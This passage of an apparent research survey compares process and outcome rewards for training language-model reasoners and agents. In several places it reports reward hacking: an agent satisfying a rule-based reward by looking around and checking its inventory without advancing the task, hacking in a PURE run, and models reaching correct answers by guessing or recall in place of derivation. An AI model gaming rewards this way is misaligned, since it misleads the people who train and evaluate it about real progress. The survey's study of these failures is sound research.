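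**Qwen models.** Every row of the table uses Qwen policies, and some Qwen models get better at mathematics even when training rewards them at random, so an improvement over the starting model doesn't prove that a reward carries useful information. A difference between the results of two rewards is better evidence, but it may partly reflect how strongly each reward brings out habits the model already had. The results for VinePPO and process advantage verifiers deserve more weight because they come from other model families.

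Most of the policies in these experiments have 9 billion parameters or fewer. A larger policy could need step rewards less because it succeeds more often, or more because its developers train it on harder problems. The published comparisons can't show which effect is stronger. A larger policy may also be better at finding flaws in a verifier.

Most of these studies grade only the final answer, so they may miss the main benefit of step rewards. In the 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues, outcome and process feedback led to similar final-answer error but very different trace error (mistakes in the reasoning steps). *Reward Granularity in RLVR* shows that answers can also improve while reasoning gets worse.

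### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would start every run from the same model and give it the same problems, reference answers and total computing time, including the time spent on building and running any verifier. The researchers would tune each method equally hard and repeat each run several times, with at least one model from outside the Qwen family. These runs would separate the possible explanations:

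- an outcome run that replaces all-right and all-wrong groups, as the baseline;
- an outcome run with sampled continuations, as in VinePPO, to measure the value of better credit assignment alone;
- a run with a verifier trained only on outcomes, to see whether a learned model can supply this credit more cheaply;
- a run with a verifier trained on a stronger model's judgements, and another in which the policy imitates that model's solutions, to separate step rewards from borrowed knowledge;
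- a run in which the software shuffles the step scores within each solution.

If shuffled step scores worked as well as the real ones, the gain could not come from crediting the right steps. This is plausible because VeriGate got about two thirds of its improvement from a single score for each solution.

The researchers would also need to test more than accuracy. People who don't know which run produced a solution could check the reasoning behind correct answers, as Uesato and colleagues' annotators did. The runs should last long enough to reveal reward hacking, which appeared in one PURE run only after about 270 updates.

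## Do step verifiers help with proofs and with agents?

A simple rule can check the answer to a calculation, but a proof has no short answer to check, and an agent may take dozens of actions before it succeeds or fails. Models trained to grade whole proofs have worked well as a source of training rewards. Scoring individual steps has brought larger gains for agents than in mathematics, though so far mostly with small models and simulated tasks.

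### Right answers without a derivation

When a problem has a short answer, a model can guess it and then check the guess. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models do this on science problems. The paper calls a correct solution a hack if search, guessing or recall replaces an essential part of the reasoning that the problem tests.

In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that the percentage matched, and stopped. It never calculated the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so it had not ruled them out.

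A panel of three language models checked 3,528 solutions for such shortcuts. Eleven models had written the solutions to competition problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts. A separate set of easy problems served as a control.

| Problems | Solutions with a shortcut | Newest strong models only |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Competition | 28.3% | 16.1% |
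| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.4% | 26.3% |

Among correct answers to the harder problems, the share that contained a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1.

These rates are approximate. The panel agreed with expert labels on 75% of 300 solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the honest solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but with those error rates the panel would undercount shortcuts only if they made up more than about 30% of solutions.

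The definition also covers some sound reasoning. One model found six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product by testing numbers near the product's sixth root. Prime factorisation is unique, so this search proves its answer, but the study counts it as a hack because it avoids the intended number theory.

When the researchers told three strong models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to give up, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% under the strictest instructions. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from answers that used shortcuts.

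A step verifier does not solve the problem by itself, because a numerical search can be free of mistakes and still skip the derivation. In a test on solutions with correct answers, a checker that looked for wrong steps flagged 85% of those that used shortcuts, but also 53% of those without shortcuts.

Ren and colleagues conjecture that outcome rewards encourage shortcuts, because a lucky guess earns the full reward and giving up earns nothing, but they didn't test this with a training experiment. Newer GPT and Gemini models took fewer shortcuts than their predecessors, while Claude Opus 4.8 took more than 4.7, so comparing versions doesn't show whether the conjecture is right.

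### Grading whole proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2*, which DeepSeek published in November 2025, trains a verifier to read a proof, list its faults and give it one of three scores:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof;
- 0.5 for a sound argument with minor errors or missing details;
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or gap.

Experts graded an initial set of proofs. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verifier for matching their grades:

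reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

Under this reward, a verifier that gives 0 to a proof deserving 0 earns the full reward even if the fault it describes doesn't exist. TIPS has the same weakness because it rewards only the final verdict.

The developers therefore trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults the verifier reports are real and justify its score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

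The policy writes a proof followed by an assessment of its own work, and receives

reward = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

A worthless proof earns 0 if the policy presents it as perfect and 0.24 if the policy accurately describes its faults. The policy therefore gains by reporting the faults, but it gains more by repairing them, since a perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

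As the policy improved, its proofs became harder to grade. The developers had the verifier check each new proof many times. They then had the meta-verifier examine the faults the verifier found. In the last two rounds of training, labels made this way replaced human ones.

The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a large amount of computation per problem. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90.

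The verifier comments on individual steps but gives the whole proof one score, which applies to every token. The results therefore support rewarding good reasoning, but they don't show whether crediting each step separately would help further. The verifier and the policy came from the same base model, so they may miss the same errors.

### Exact checking with proof assistants

A proof assistant such as Lean removes the need for a learned judge. A person or a model writes the statement and proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every inference follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. If a step fails, Lean reports where.

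The digit-cancelling step from the school example would fail as a general rule because (10a + b)/(10b + c) does not equal a/c for all digits. For example, 12/23 is not 1/3.

Lean's check is exact only for the formalised statement. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, and so does any number divided by zero. A careless translation can therefore produce a theorem that is easier than the original problem or means something else. *DeepSeekMath-V2* avoids translation by working in ordinary mathematical language, but its judgements can be wrong.

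Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof by having it search for Lean proofs of about 80 million statements, which a language model had translated from ordinary mathematics. Each proof step reduced the reward by one point, which favoured short proofs. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) used GRPO with a reward of 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 if it did not. Early in training, it also penalised proofs that left out the intermediate claims of an earlier plan.

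Lean checks every step, so an accepted proof has no trace error. But a reward for acceptance is still a single reward per proof, and if every attempt fails, GRPO provides no training signal, just as when every final answer is wrong. Rewarding the number of valid steps before the first error would provide a signal, but a valid step may not help finish the proof. In the Game of 24, for example, adding 13 and 10 is correct arithmetic but can leave no way to reach 24.

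### One question for every action

Outcome rewards are especially uninformative for agents. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, an agent may take 50 actions to find a cup, heat it and put it in a cabinet. In WebShop, it searches a simulated shop for a product that fits a description, chooses its options and buys it. With only an outcome reward, GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit.

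Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, take step scores from Jev 1.13, a general model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities. For each action, they ask whether it made progress towards the task. They use no step labels and do no further training of the model. Their method, DM-PRM, computes

advantage of a step = (GRPO advantage) + w × (probability − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

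The mean and standard deviation cover all the steps in eight attempts at the task. Suppose they are 0.30 and 0.25. A step with a probability of 0.80, such as opening a fridge that may contain the food, then gets a credit of +2, and a step with a probability of 0.05, such as looking around again, gets −1.

These credits remain when all eight attempts in a group fail, which happened in 9 of the first 16 groups on ALFWorld and 14 of the first 16 on WebShop.

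In WebShop, an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases score low and its searches score high. Training on these scores taught it to browse more and buy less. The researchers therefore changed the formula to compare each action only with others of the same type, such as one purchase with another.

The experiments compared success rates after training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. GiGPO and GraphGPO also assign credit to steps, but they derive it from the outcomes of attempts that pass through the same states.

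| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

DM-PRM adds 13 to 29 points to GRPO but only 2 to 5 to GraphGPO, so much of the improvement can come from using outcomes better. Scoring took less than 2% of training time and cost under $20 per run.

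The results depended on where the scores came from. The researchers also tried a rule that gave 0 to actions that were invalid, repetitive or without effect, and 1 to all others. After 60 iterations with this rule, the success rate in familiar rooms was 11.4%, compared with 37.1% for GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM. The agent had learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task.

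Jev is a closed model, and the researchers don't know what data it was trained on, so part of the gain may again come from knowledge it already had. They also give Jev the outcome of each attempt. Its scores still reflect more than that outcome, since on ALFWorld the kind of action explains several times as much of their variation as success or failure does.

### Testing the decisive moment

Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use a judge only to decide where to look. Their method, ProVer, works on tasks that the policy solves in some attempts, but in fewer than half:

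1. A judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compares a successful attempt with the failed ones and picks up to four consecutive actions that may explain the difference.
2. The system restores the environment to its state just before those actions and has the policy finish the task eight times. It does the same from the state just after them.
3. If the success rate is higher afterwards, the difference becomes a bonus for those actions.

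Suppose two of eight original attempts succeeded. This version of GRPO only subtracts the average reward, 0.25, so every action in a successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75. If two of eight continuations from just before the chosen actions succeed, and six of eight from just after them do, those actions get another 0.50, for a total of 1.25.

Jung and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models on ALFWorld, WebShop and a question-answering task with a search tool. The table shows average success on the three.

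| Training | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| GiGPO | 55.5% | 59.9% |
| CriticSearch, which rewards a model's step labels directly | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| ProVer | 59.4% | 64.4% |

The second row shows that extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. Choosing the actions at random doesn't work either. With the larger model, this averaged 59.7%, slightly below GRPO. The published error ranges come from repeated evaluations, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

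ProVer takes less compute than sampling after every step, as VinePPO does, and increased the amount of text the 4-billion-parameter policy generated by 2% to 17%. Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of the chance of success. If the policy has a 50% chance of success both before and after some useless actions, luck alone produces a positive difference about 40% of the time. ProVer keeps only positive differences, so these errors don't cancel out.

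The two methods also suit different tasks. ProVer needs an environment that it can restore and at least one success, while DM-PRM needs neither.

### Rewarding useful searches

A search agent can reach the right answer after several useless searches, or despite them. In an early comparison, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, scored each partial solution by sampling ways to finish it and averaging

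(quality of the answer) × α^(number of steps)

where α is at most 1. If α were 0.9, a perfect answer would count for 0.73 after three steps and 0.53 after six.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from about 13,000 pairs of better and worse steps, drawn from 4,603 questions. It outperformed Search-R1, which had learned from final answers to 90,000 questions. But GPT-4o had written the steps, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of step feedback from the effect of learning from a stronger model.

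*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) needs no outside judge. The agent records the facts it finds, and software groups those with the same meaning. A fact's value is

(S + ε) / (N + 2ε) − (success rate of the whole group)

where N is the number of attempts that found the fact, S is the number of those that succeeded, and ε moves estimates from few attempts towards one half. Suppose ε is 1, three of eight attempts succeed, and two of the three attempts that found a fact are among them. The fact's value is 0.60 − 0.375, or about +0.23. The search that found it and the step that recorded it share the credit.

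With a 7-billion-parameter model, this gave an average exact-match score of 51.2 on seven question-answering tests, 3.2 points above the best competing method. A fact may still appear in successful attempts without contributing to their success. The formula also favours rare facts when every attempt fails, because ε affects them more.

*OASES* (2026) instead rewards each search by how much it improves the model's ability to answer the original question. These rewards telescope, so the model gets no reward for repeating a search that adds nothing.

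Researchers differ on what to do when all attempts fail. *ARBOR* (2026) argues that process rewards matter most when all attempts have the same outcome. *HaPRL* (2026), on agents that search with images, gives process credit only to right answers, as *PAPO* does, so its agents learn nothing when all attempts fail.

### Verifiers that run code

A verifier trained on mathematics may not work for agents, such as those that analyze data. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* tested three general PRMs, including ThinkPRM and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, on part of the DABStep benchmark. With 16 attempts, ThinkPRM raised accuracy from 32.7% to 40.0%, but none of the three beat a majority vote.

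The verifiers made two characteristic mistakes. First, they missed silent errors, in which code runs but gives the wrong result. One verifier approved a step in which an agent claimed to have drawn a risk zone on a map, although the saved image had no such zone. Second, they penalized exploratory steps, such as guessing a column name and getting an error message, even though the agent learns something about the file from the error and can correct itself in the next step.

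The researchers built DataPRM, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, to avoid both. It can run its own code to inspect the data and intermediate results, and it gives correctable errors a different score from irrecoverable ones. It learned from just over 7,000 examples.

DataPRM improved policies by 7.21% on ScienceAgentBench and 11.28% on DABStep when used for best-of-N selection. Policies trained by reinforcement learning with its scores reached 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, outperforming training on outcomes alone on both benchmarks.

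### Finding the first wrong action

On the AgentProcessBench test, verifiers often differ from human labellers on where an agent first went wrong. First-error accuracy is the share of attempts in which a verifier marks the same first wrong action as the labellers, or both mark none.

| Verifier | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted only | 43.7% |
| The same model after TIPS | 49.1% |
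| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with thinking | 65.8% |

The last two come from tests by Fan, Ye and colleagues. They found that even strong models approved too many steps and had the most trouble with neutral ones. Whether opening a page was worthwhile may depend on what the agent does with it later.

TIPS gains less here than on ProcessBench, which Fan, Cong and colleagues attribute to the looser link between an agent's steps and its outcome.

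Step labels still helped models choose between finished attempts. Fan, Ye and colleagues had five models pick one of eight attempts at each task from GAIA, a test for general assistants. All five chose better when they used step labels to decide between attempts they had judged successful. The best model's score rose from 56.6% to 64.2%, compared with 49.1% for a majority vote. The percentages are consistent with a test of 53 tasks, so the rise would be four tasks.

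### Why noisy scores can still help

Finding the first error is harder than scoring most steps correctly. If a verifier judges each step correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it identifies a first error at step 8 only 43% of the time, because it must get all eight judgements right.

Training doesn't require a verifier to score every action correctly. Suppose a verifier scores a useful action higher than a useless one in only 60% of comparisons. Over 400 comparisons, the useful action will score higher about 240 times, give or take 10, so many small updates can together move the policy in the right direction.

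Averaging doesn't remove errors that follow a pattern. The low scores for purchases in WebShop always pushed the agent away from buying, and a policy may learn to exploit other patterns as it trains.

ProVer limits the damage from a judge's mistakes by testing its choices, and its results suggest that a better judge isn't always necessary. Jung and colleagues tried four judges with the 4-billion-parameter policy, and all of them beat random choice on average. The policy averaged 62.4% with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 64.4% with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and 62.8% with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model.
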